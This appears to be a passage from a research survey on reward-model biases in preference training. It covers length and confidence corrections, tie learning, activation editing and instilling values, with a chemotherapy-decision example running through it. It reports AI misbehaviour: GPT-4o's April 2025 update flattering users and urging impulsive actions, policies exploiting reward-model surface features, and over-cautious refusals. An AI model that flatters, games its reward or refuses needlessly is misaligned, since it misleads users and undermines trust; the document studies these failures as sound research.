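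The correction did modest damage. For two of the reward models, the replies selected after the correction won 48.2% and 48.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with those selected before it. For two others, they won slightly more than half. The largest loss was in maths, where RM-RB2's selections fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. A different correction, which one of the auditors had helped develop, improved the AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models.

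Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester using a fixed set of responses can't in general distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on what the policy tends to write, and they construct four starting policies for which the same correction has identical test results but four different outcomes. A developer can estimate the outcome by reweighting test responses drawn from the starting policy, but the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that this policy rarely wrote. They also surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without strengthening another.

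One training experiment subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. At the strongest setting, average replies shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The team thinks optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it lower. That is plausible, but most of the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the drop in accuracy, and the team didn't check whether the reward model was rewarding confidence. The experiment used one policy and one reward model.

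The pressure could also shift towards sycophancy. The team analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreement usually needs some explanation. A correction that favours short replies could therefore also favour agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

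### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

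A small change in how reward signals are weighted can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for unwarranted agreement and the thumbs signal adds 3. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, agreeing lowers the combined reward by 0.2 points, so training discourages it. At 30%, agreeing raises the reward by 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. It tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but none of the offline tests it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model does well on both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released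 it anyway because of the users' response.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

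### Optimising replies about dying

The four test replies to the 79-year-old woman show how selection could affect this kind of advice. One of the test's invented reward models scores warm replies above plain ones and, among equally warm replies, gives higher scores to those that leave the decision to her. Suppose that half of a policy's drafts leave the decision to her (49% plain, 1% warm) and the other half press her (10% plain, 40% warm).

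| Drafts per reply | Selected replies that leave the decision to her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

A few drafts are enough to find a warm reply, but nearly all the warm replies press her. With 256 drafts, there is usually a warm one that respects her decision, and that one is selected. Stronger selection fixes the problem here only because warmth has just two levels in this example. A real reply can nearly always be a little more comforting. In the randomised trial with filmed consultations, patients found the more optimistic doctor more compassionate, so a policy that is further optimised to sound kind may end up overstating her prospects.

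Which way optimisation pushes the policy depends on whose feedback the developer uses. Annotators who like practical steps and optimism would push it towards Response B. Patients might click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks would push the policy towards agreeing with whatever each patient already thinks. It would tell this woman that stopping is right, and it would tell another woman, who wants a third round because she wrongly expects a cure, to continue treatment.

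Correcting for length wouldn't necessarily help. Replies might shrink from Response B's 250 words towards Response A's 60 without asking, as A does, what the woman hopes to be well enough for. Lamparth and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, which its researchers blamed on over-cautious refusals. For this woman, such a refusal might be one sentence telling her to ask her oncologist.

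Waiting to measure long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, suits advice that people can judge later. But if she has the third round, she will never know what the months without it would have been like, and she may die before anyone asks her. Her family could answer for her, but they may have wanted her to continue when she didn't.

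## Removing surface features during training

When developers know that a reward model responds to a surface feature, they can try to stop it from doing so. They can add training pairs in which the feature doesn't predict which response is preferred, design the reward model to handle the feature separately, or edit the reward model after training. They can also change the numerical representation of text that a model uses.

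### Pairs without a winner

Developers can edit responses they have already collected, though they can't assign features to them at random the way the life-stories researchers assigned ages at death. Bharadwaj and colleagues added features only to rejected responses, which trains a reward model to give lower scores to responses with those features. A milder method is to make two versions of a response that differ only in the feature and treat them as equally good.

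*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pair a tie. It analyses a simple policy whose implied reward is a weighted sum of features. A surface feature gains weight in this policy if it is more common in winning responses or tends to accompany something that wins. In a tie, the two responses differ only in the surface feature and each wins half the time, so the feature doesn't predict which response wins.

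Suppose an annotator preferred this reply to the 79-year-old woman: "Stopping would be reasonable, and so would continuing. It depends on how you would feel during the extra months and what you want them for. The decision is yours." A developer who wants the model to ignore bullet points would then do the following.

1. Copy the reply and put a bullet point in front of each of the three sentences, without changing any words.
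2. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs and use it to score both versions. Suppose the bulleted version scores 2 points higher. This difference is the tie's margin, m.
3. Do the same for many other replies, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.
4. In each remaining tie, pick one version at random and label it the winner.
5. Add the ties to the ordinary pairs and train a new model from the original starting point.

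Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is 1.13 at a margin of 2 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, at a margin of zero, so training pushes the two scores together. The size of the gradient is ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the margin. This is 0.38 for a margin of 2 but only 0.05 for a margin of 0.2. A tied pair whose scores are already almost equal therefore has little effect on training, which is why the third step discards it.

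Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with a billion parameters that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and random noise determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. With 500 ties selected by margin, the model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties selected at random. In another task, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

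The example with two weights shows what ties can and can't repair. There, the reward model had a noisy reading of the value, with weight a, and a precise measure of length, with weight b. Suppose the developer adds k ties for every ordinary pair. The reading is the same for both versions in a tie, and their lengths differ by a typical amount. The ties then add k × b² to the average squared error, and the second of the two equations becomes

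ap + b(1 + k) = p

With the same noise and correlation as before (s² = 1 and p = 0.8), the results are:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on the reading | Weight on length | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy when value and length conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 83% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 77% | 62% |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 64% |

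Accuracy on ordinary pairs falls because length helped predict those labels. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would conclude that the ties had made the model worse. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs improves a great deal but stops at 64%, because the ties reduce the model's reliance on length without making it better at recognizing the value.

In the hotel task, the researchers could make perfect ties because they had decided what made a hotel good. Moya and colleagues say their study doesn't address how to make reliable ties, and that natural preference data will need edits that leave a response's quality unchanged. Selecting by margin could make a bad edit more harmful. If an edit accidentally changes a response's meaning, a good reward model should score the two versions very differently, so the faulty tie would have a large margin and be among the first selected.

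### Separating the feature inside the model

Another approach changes the reward model's design instead of the pairs. ODIN, from 2024, had separate outputs for length and quality, so developers could train a policy on the quality output alone. This works for a feature the designers have thought of and can measure.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea and proves when it works. The paper assumes that hidden factors produce each text. Some vary with a recorded property S, such as length or the presence of a flattering phrase, and the others are independent of it. The method compresses each text into two lists of numbers, one that may depend on S and one that training pushes to be independent of it. The reward model receives only the second list.

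With unlimited data, the independent list is guaranteed to contain all the information in the factors that don't vary with S, and nothing else. The guarantee requires only two values of S, but a text must fully determine its hidden factors, and changing S must noticeably change how often anything involving the unwanted factors occurs.

The guarantee protects only factors unrelated to S. If replies that leave the decision to the patient tend to be shorter, respect for her decision is related to length, and the method would treat that respect as something to remove. Developers would need data in which short and long replies were equally likely to respect her decision.

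The method can still help when this condition fails. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right" mostly before correct answers, so correctness seems to have been related to the phrase. They varied how strongly the phrase was correlated with correctness in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. This is a clear improvement, but it is not far above guessing. The experiment also used BERT and GPT-2, which are small, old language models.

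Another result doesn't require anyone to name S. It uses several annotators, each of whom scores texts by a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. Every annotator must respond to all the factors that matter, no irrelevant factor may influence all the annotators, and the annotators' weights must vary enough. The factors to keep are then the ones that influence all the annotators.

If every annotator likes long replies, this method will keep length as if it were a real reason. Ng and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable, because a surface feature that influences everybody looks exactly like a real reason. The method can also discard a real reason that some annotators ignore. For example, if one annotator never considers how a decision affects the family, the method would treat that effect as irrelevant. Disagreement about prolonging life doesn't cause this problem, because all the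 annotators respond to it, whether for or against. The published experiments cover only the version in which someone names the feature.

### Editing a reward model that already exists

Developers often use reward models that someone else has trained, and may prefer to correct one without training it again. *One Bias After Another* describes a simple way to do this. The team first collects texts with and without a feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. They average the reward model's internal activity over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p in the model's internal space. When the model reads a new text and produces the activity h, they replace it with

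h − (p · h)p

and calculate the score from that. The score can then no longer depend on anything along p.

The team tested this on the same five reward models that Lamparth and colleagues used. The table's accuracy columns show how often each model scored a correct maths answer above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers were about as long as the short correct ones. The hedging columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, over four sets of questions, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

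| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long, after the edit | Loss from hedging | Loss after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| RM-RB2 (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

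The oldest model, OpenAssistant, did well on long correct answers only because it scored long answers higher, and the edit reduced its accuracy on them to roughly chance. The developers of the other four models had tried to remove any preference for length, and these models often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The edit reduced this bias toward concise answers in all four, although the change for Skywork (Llama, 8B) was not statistically significant.

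The edit therefore reduced the length and hedging biases. It also reduced the preference for answers in a particular position in a list, but only in some of the models. Editing out all three biases at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length edit also helped when the reward models chose among 64 replies to one prompt. In that setting, the correction that Lamparth and colleagues audited had often reversed the length bias.

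Sycophancy persisted, although the team wanted the models to reject users' wrong suggestions while still accepting correct ones. On one set of questions, the edit reduced how often Skywork (Qwen, 8B) accepted a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model had got wrong by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths problems, RM-RB2 accepted wrong suggestions more often and correct ones less often after the edit. The direction that the team removed didn't distinguish between agreeing with a correct suggestion and agreeing with a wrong one. The models also kept their slight preferences for text typical of particular language models. The team thinks that removing a single direction couldn't eliminate these preferences, because they are mixed up with content and vary from prompt to prompt.

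In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a finer edit. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy, and passed both versions through a reward model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, to split the model's internal activity into separate features. They picked the ten that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, nearly all in the early layers, and set these to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

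On RM-Bench, the average accuracy of six reward models rose from 46.2% to 53.5% in the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0% in the easy comparisons and by one point in the normal ones. The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, since RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer and the edit targeted only Markdown.

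Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a sparse autoencoder is necessary seems too strong. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% when they removed the effect of Markdown without one, but their method subtracted the same amount from every response, even those without Markdown. In two models, this produced a strong preference for plain text. *One Bias After Another* removed only what each response contained along the chosen direction, without using a sparse autoencoder.

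The edit can also remove useful information. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in one reward model and switched them off in Tülu's reward model. That model's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones. They suspect that it had used the same features to judge whether a response was clear and well organised.

### Same view, different words

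A reward model would rely less on surface features if it could detect the value more accurately. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe work on this problem for text embeddings in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Ordinary embeddings mostly capture whether two texts share a topic and wording, but Blair and colleagues want them to capture whether a person who holds one view would agree with another.

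For example, consider three statements about chemotherapy:

- "I would refuse a third round. A few more months in hospital are not worth it to me."
- "I would accept a third round. A few more months in hospital are worth it to me."
- "By then I'd rather be at home, even if it meant less time."

The person who wrote the first statement would agree with the third and reject the second, even though the second has nearly the same words as the first. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o turn real opinions on public issues into 875 test cases of this kind. One widely used embedding model placed the first statement closer to the one with the same view than to the one with similar wording in 48.3% of cases. Three other models did so in only 6% to 27%.

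They then trained the models on similar triplets about other issues, rewarding them for placing the reworded view closer than the reversed one. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for the best model, but only to 27% and 33% for two of the others. The researchers stopped training early because the statement with similar wording is always the wrong one in these triplets, so a model trained for long enough would learn to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement instead of ignoring it.

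The best model's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6% on real votes from 11 online discussions about topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. The gain is smaller because people who hold the same view often use the same words, so wording usually indicates their view fairly well. When Blair and colleagues instead used votes on each topic to learn which parts of the original embedding mattered, accuracy reached 77.6%. About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to do better than the general method.

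A reward model could use these embeddings as an input, though they are not reward models themselves. In the two-weight example, this would reduce the noise in the reading of the value, whereas ties do not change that noise. Blair and colleagues warn that the embeddings represent people's preferences imperfectly and should not be the basis for binding decisions.

### Someone has to say what is surface

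Developers have to judge whether a feature such as bullets should matter, because a program that adds or removes bullets can't tell. They make that judgement when they write a tie, record S or choose the texts that define a direction. Blair and colleagues make it when they instruct GPT-4o to keep a text's stance and values but change its vocabulary and framing. This is sensible for a debate about the minimum wage, but it fits less well when someone is talking to a dying woman, because the framing can matter a great deal to her.

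Deciding which features are spurious takes judgement, even with a precise definition. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, with the other features fixed, the true reward doesn't depend on it on average. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, and they point out that it is sometimes impossible to tell from preference data whether a feature is spurious or relevant.

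Software such as UNMASK or Movva and colleagues' program can look for candidate features to remove, which makes developers less likely to overlook one. But the programs identify only what predicts the choices, so someone still has to decide whether people would want bold text, practical advice or refusals to count.

Before labelling replies with and without bullet points as ties, developers could also show annotators both versions of each reply and use the ties only if people choose each version about half the time. With 100 judgements, the result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. An even split could still mean that half the annotators like bullets and half dislike them. A developer might accept such a disagreement about formatting, but not about how frankly to discuss death. The result also depends on who is asked, since healthy crowdworkers and people with advanced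 cancer may disagree about which differences are superficial.

### When a correction goes too far

Removing a feature can cause new problems even if everyone agrees that it is superficial. Attempts to remove a preference for length seem to have left four of the five reward models biased against long answers, and the length penalty described earlier made a policy more confident and less accurate.

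Adjusting the strength of a correction can help. *One Bias After Another* attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers, and measured the correlation between the confidence a reward model favoured and whether the model could identify the right answer. Fully removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork (Qwen, 8B), but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork (Llama, 8B). Removing them at half strength raised it to 0.33 in the Qwen model and left it at 0.35 in the Llama model. The right strength therefore has to be measured for each reward model.

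To detect when one bias replaces another, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to select responses from, or to train, at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. They argue that this testing is still necessary when several features are corrected at once. The tests would detect the shift from length to confidence, but not a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

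### Taking out the warmth

Warmth is a hard case because it can hide bad advice but is also part of treating a dying person well. Sun and colleagues tested their method on a similar feature, politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected responses lowered a reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%. Politeness had no bearing on which response was right in that test, so the model lost no useful information by ignoring it.

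Two of the four test replies to the 79-year-old woman leave the decision to her, one plain and one warm. Suppose a developer labels these two a tie and adds many similar ties on other subjects. If the training works, warmth will no longer affect the score, so the reward model will stop preferring a warm reply that presses her to continue over a plain one that respects her decision. But it will also give no credit for "I'm so sorry you're going through this."

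The policy wouldn't necessarily become cold, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model would tend to preserve that model's tone. But a mild length penalty, introduced for some other reason, could lead the policy to drop the sympathetic sentences, since the reward model would no longer reward them.

Developers could leave warmth alone and correct only features that people rarely want. This would keep the kindness, but a comforting reply could still be preferred because it gives her false hope. Removing a single direction for warmth probably wouldn't remove the false hope and keep the kindness, because that direction would be much the same in an honest reply and a misleading one. Removing a direction failed with agreement for the same reason.

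Ties could be limited to questions where tone is irrelevant, such as arithmetic questions. This wouldn't help the simple policy that Moya and colleagues analyse, because it gives each feature one weight for all prompts, so a tie about arithmetic would also reduce the credit for kindness to a patient. A large network could in principle learn to treat the two cases differently, but their experiments don't test this.

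A developer who wants warmth to count, but less than the woman's right to decide, needs pairs in which one reply is preferred. If both replies leave the decision to her, the warm one should be preferred to the plain one, but if the warm reply presses her to continue and the plain one leaves the decision to her, the plain one should be preferred. Someone who thinks the assistant should encourage her to continue would label the second kind of pair the opposite way, and removing surface features can't determine which label is right.

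## Training a chosen outlook into a model that already has one

After developers decide which replies to the 79-year-old woman are right, they still have to train a model to adopt the outlook behind those replies. The model's pretraining data included many opinions about death, and the model already has leanings, like the reward models that favored "Freedom" or "Love" depending on their base model. After training, someone also has to check whether the model has learned the outlook or has only learned to sound like people who hold it.

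Stoicism makes a good test because its doctrine and its manner are both distinctive. The ancient Stoics taught that virtue is the only good. They called health, wealth and even staying alive "indifferent", meaning they don't affect whether a person lives well.

### Three hundred passages from Seneca and Epictetus

Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026), in *StoicLLM*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Qwen3 (four billion), on 100 to 300 preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair was a passage by Seneca or Epictetus in a modern scholarly translation. Claude wrote a question that the passage could answer, and the two small models' own answers to that question served as the rejected responses. The team trained the models with ORPO and AlphaPO, two methods related to DPO. An instruction to be a Stoic philosopher came before every question in both training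 and the test.

Three leading AI models then graded answers to 100 new questions about modern life, giving 1 to 5 points on each of eight criteria for a total of 8 to 40. The table shows Qwen3's marks before training, after AlphaPO training on 300 pairs, and with example answers in the prompt instead of training.

| Criterion | Untrained | Trained | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue as the highest good | 3.62 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
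| Indifference to externals, including death | 3.57 | 3.92 | 4.72 |
| Rational self-governance | 4.36 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| Acceptance of fate | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Mastery over passions | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.11 |
| Duty to all people | 1.78 | 2.19 | 1.82 |
| Stoic vocabulary | 3.93 | 4.69 | 4.85 |
| Resemblance to Stoic writers | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| Total | 27.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 |

Qwen3 improved most in vocabulary, which accounts for about a quarter of its gain. Llama improved more overall, from 17.7 to 25.1 with ORPO. Its largest gain was in indifference to externals (2.23 to 3.70), slightly ahead of vocabulary (2.17 to 3.31). If the judges' marks for doctrine are reliable, Llama learned some of the doctrine as well as the Greek terms.

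There are reasons to doubt those marks. In every training pair, an ancient author wrote the chosen text and a small chatbot wrote the rejected one, so authorship is confounded with doctrine. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis implies that a learner can fit such pairs perfectly by telling the two writers apart. It might learn to avoid numbered lists, to address the reader sternly, or to treat death as indifferent, and the pairs give it no reason to pick the last. The rejected answers may even have been fairly Stoic, since Qwen3 scored 27.8 without any training when told to be a Stoic.

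One published answer illustrates the risk. When asked how to manage screen time without feeling left out, the best trained version of Llama replied in the voice of a stern old teacher and supported its advice with a line it attributed to Lucretius. Lucretius was an Epicurean, and the Stoics argued against Epicureanism.

The judges' marks for vocabulary also correlated with their marks for doctrine, at between 0.64 and 0.82 for five of the six doctrinal criteria. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because answers with more Stoic ideas would naturally use more Stoic words. The correlation was only 0.33 for the sixth criterion, duty to all people, which the models failed to show. No model reached 2.2 on it.

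Khan and colleagues attribute this failure to the base models. Examples in the prompt barely raised the mark for duty, so they conclude that small models don't know enough about this part of ethics for any method to bring it out. But in their table, training raised Qwen3's mark for duty by 0.41 points and the examples by 0.04, which weakens this argument a little. The questions could also be responsible. A good Stoic answer about screen time needn't mention universal justice, so an answer by Seneca himself might also have scored 2. The paper doesn't report marks for the authentic passages, which would be the easiest way to check.

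Better pairs would hold the manner fixed while the doctrine varies, or the reverse. For the woman considering chemotherapy, a tester could compare these two invented sentences:

- "Seize every month the physicians hold out to you, my friend, for length of days is the one treasure worth guarding."
- "Extra months aren't good or bad in themselves. What you do with them is what counts, and that part is up to you."

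The first reads like an ancient letter but contradicts Stoicism, while the second is Stoic but sounds like a chatbot. A model that learned Stoic doctrine should prefer the second, and one that learned to write like Seneca should prefer the first. The 300 training pairs reward both kinds of learning equally.

### One value at a time

Developers can also try to instil a single value, such as honesty or empathy, using preference pairs they already have. Arora, Schluter and colleagues did this for 15 values and eight models from three families in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026). They had a language model list the values expressed in each response in four public datasets, then selected the pairs in which exactly one response expressed the target value. They made that response the winner, reversing the original label if necessary. For empathy, they reversed slightly more than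 half of the 66,509 labels.

They trained the models on these pairs with DPO and had the models write on 212 political issues. They then used the same tagging method to measure how often the target value appeared. The table gives the average over all 15 values.

| Model | No change | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
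| OLMo 2, post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, post-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Training the post-trained models on thousands of preference pairs had much less effect than a single instruction to express the value. The training had a clearer effect on the base model, which did not follow the instruction before this training.

These percentages count how often a tagger detects a value in a text, which is a weak measure of whether the model holds it. The same method chose the training pairs and scored the results, so any phrase it wrongly tags as empathic would count as a success in both. When people checked samples of the training data, they found the target value in 77% of responses on average, but in only 38% of the responses tagged as empathic. Arora and colleagues think people expect empathy from every chatbot, so they notice it only when a response goes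 further than usual. That may be right, but a model trained on such data could still be scored as fully empathic after learning only a few sympathetic phrases.

How often a value appears also depends on the topic. Justice appeared in about half of the answers after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. An essay on fascism or cryptocurrency regulation gives a model more opportunity to mention justice than to express curiosity.

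Models trained for one value often expressed related ones too, such as innovation in models trained for creativity and fairness in those trained for justice. All 15 values, including honesty and privacy, made models more validating and more likely to use empathetic language. In a test with 500 harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often. Models trained for creativity refused less often, and their refusals dropped more than those of models trained for deception or violence. The team measured these side effects in trained models that were also given the instruction, so the instruction may have caused some of them.

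A developer who trains a model to be honest may therefore also make it reassuring. When the model is asked about stopping treatment, an honest reply about the woman's prospects can conflict with a validating reply about her strength, and the measurements don't show which one the model would give.

### Moral words and moral positions

Research on animal welfare has addressed the difference between words and positions more directly. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages that differed in one linguistic feature. One passage might describe freeing an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft as a moral duty, while its partner would describe it as a protocol. They trained one copy of a model on 100 passages of one kind and another copy on the 100 partners, then compared the two.

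The team first measured how well each copy predicted text about animal welfare. Moral language seemed to have a strong effect, but the passages with moral language also contained more words, such as "cruelty", that appeared in the test text. When the team wrote new pairs in which both versions shared most of their welfare vocabulary, the effect almost disappeared, because the model had learned the words rather than a position.

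They then built a test in which a preference for welfare words couldn't raise the score. Each of its 50 questions has two answers that use nearly the same welfare words, but only one sides with the animals. The score is the average log-probability per token of that answer minus the average for the other. On this test, moral vocabulary in the training passages did shift the model's position. The difference between the two copies was 0.174 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.073 for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, though the Mistral result was only just statistically significant. Nine of the ten features had a significant effect on Llama, and six on Mistral.

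Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. The result for moral vocabulary fits this conclusion, but the result for certainty, which had the largest effect on Llama (0.192), fits it less well. Neither passage in the published example of certainty takes a moral position. The certain passage reports that sensors have conclusively confirmed an animal's presence, and the uncertain one reports that preliminary data suggest it.

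A difference in style could explain this. The answers that side with the animals tend to be more declarative, as the paper acknowledges, and the others contain more concessions. A model that has just read 100 confident passages may assign a higher probability to any confident answer, and one that has just read 100 hedged passages may do the same for concessions. Either shift would look like a change of position in this test. In Mistral, the larger model, certainty had almost no effect (0.013) but hedging still had one (−0.095), so its results don't settle the question.

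Before any training, both models favoured the answer that sides with the animals on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the training on Llama weakened this preference. The confident passages reduced Llama's score from 0.774 to 0.688 and the uncertain ones reduced it to 0.496, so certainty appeared to help because it lowered the score less. Only a few kinds of passage, including those with moral vocabulary, raised the score above its starting point.

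### An advantage that disappeared

Developers may want to instil a value with documents instead of example conversations, hoping the model will absorb it as a fact about the world. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers in which respected institutions find that considering animal welfare leads to better results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both models on 26 questions, using a language model to grade each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives.

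| Further training on unrelated conversations | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but most of it was gone after training on 2,500 samples of ordinary conversation. After 5,000, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A commercial assistant goes through far more training than that after its first stage, although its developers could also use far more documents.

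The first copy learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, so the documents' advantage may come from their quantity. In the last row, the second copy improved by ten points from conversations that had nothing to do with animals. Ordinary training in answering questions evidently raises the score, so the score measures skill as well as compassion, and two copies with equal scores could still differ in how much they care about animals.

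Another concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. In a separate comparison using the same templates, documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents by Grok models and 38.4% for those by Claude models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to the quality of Gemini's documents, but a judge may also favour answers that resemble its own writing.

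The study's best evidence that the model learned more than phrases is a test of compassion towards humans. The documents never mentioned humans, but models trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after further training on ordinary conversations. The test had only 15 questions, and phrases the documents used often, such as "welfare considerations", apply to people as well as animals. Still, learning only facts about animals would probably not have changed a model's answers about people.

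The team also found that documents describing compassion as typical of helpful AI assistants worked better than documents that didn't mention AI. The model may learn what a character like itself would do, which would explain why training that changes that character can undo what the model learned. Other researchers have reported that what models learn from such documents lasts through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that those researchers started from base models, while their own model had already been trained as an assistant.

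### If pretraining has supplied the concepts

Early writers on AI safety worried that human values were too numerous and too often unspoken to teach to a machine. Many researchers stopped worrying about this after language models turned out to have learned a great deal about human norms from text. In their view, a model already has concepts such as compassion and respect for a patient's wishes, and feedback only has to select among them.

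Selection needs little data in principle. Suppose pretraining has left a model with 1,000 candidate outlooks, all equally likely. Picking one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If annotators' labels are correct 73% of the time, each comparison provides at most

1 − H(0.73) = 0.16 bits

where H is the entropy of a choice with those odds. About 63 well-chosen comparisons would therefore be enough. Learning the same outlook from nothing would take far more.

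Several results in this section fit the selection view. With a short instruction, untrained Qwen3 scored 27.8 as a Stoic, higher than Llama scored after training on 300 pairs. Instructions also brought out values in the post-trained models that preference pairs had hardly changed. Both of Brazilek and Dunn's models sided with animals before anyone trained them to. The models in the Deep Value Benchmark recognised a value in 95% of cases once it was named.

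But the calculation assumes that each comparison rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Pretraining supplies concepts of style as well as value, so the candidates include both "treat death as indifferent" and "write like a translated Roman". If every chosen response fits both, as in the Deep Value Benchmark, more examples like these can't separate them. A few pairs may be enough, but someone has to know which candidates to separate and write pairs that do so.

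Pretraining can even make this harder. A model that already knows Seneca's style can adopt it immediately, without having to learn it from the examples, and may do so before it has any reason to adopt his doctrine. Instructions are less ambiguous than examples, since a developer can write that the doctrine matters and the prose style doesn't. The models tested in the Deep Value Benchmark barely responded to such an instruction, though they were older and had to infer the value for themselves.

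### How many lives for one life

Even if training selects the right concept, the model may not act on it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that this part of the problem remains unsolved, because models form their own preferences that differ from the human norms they know.

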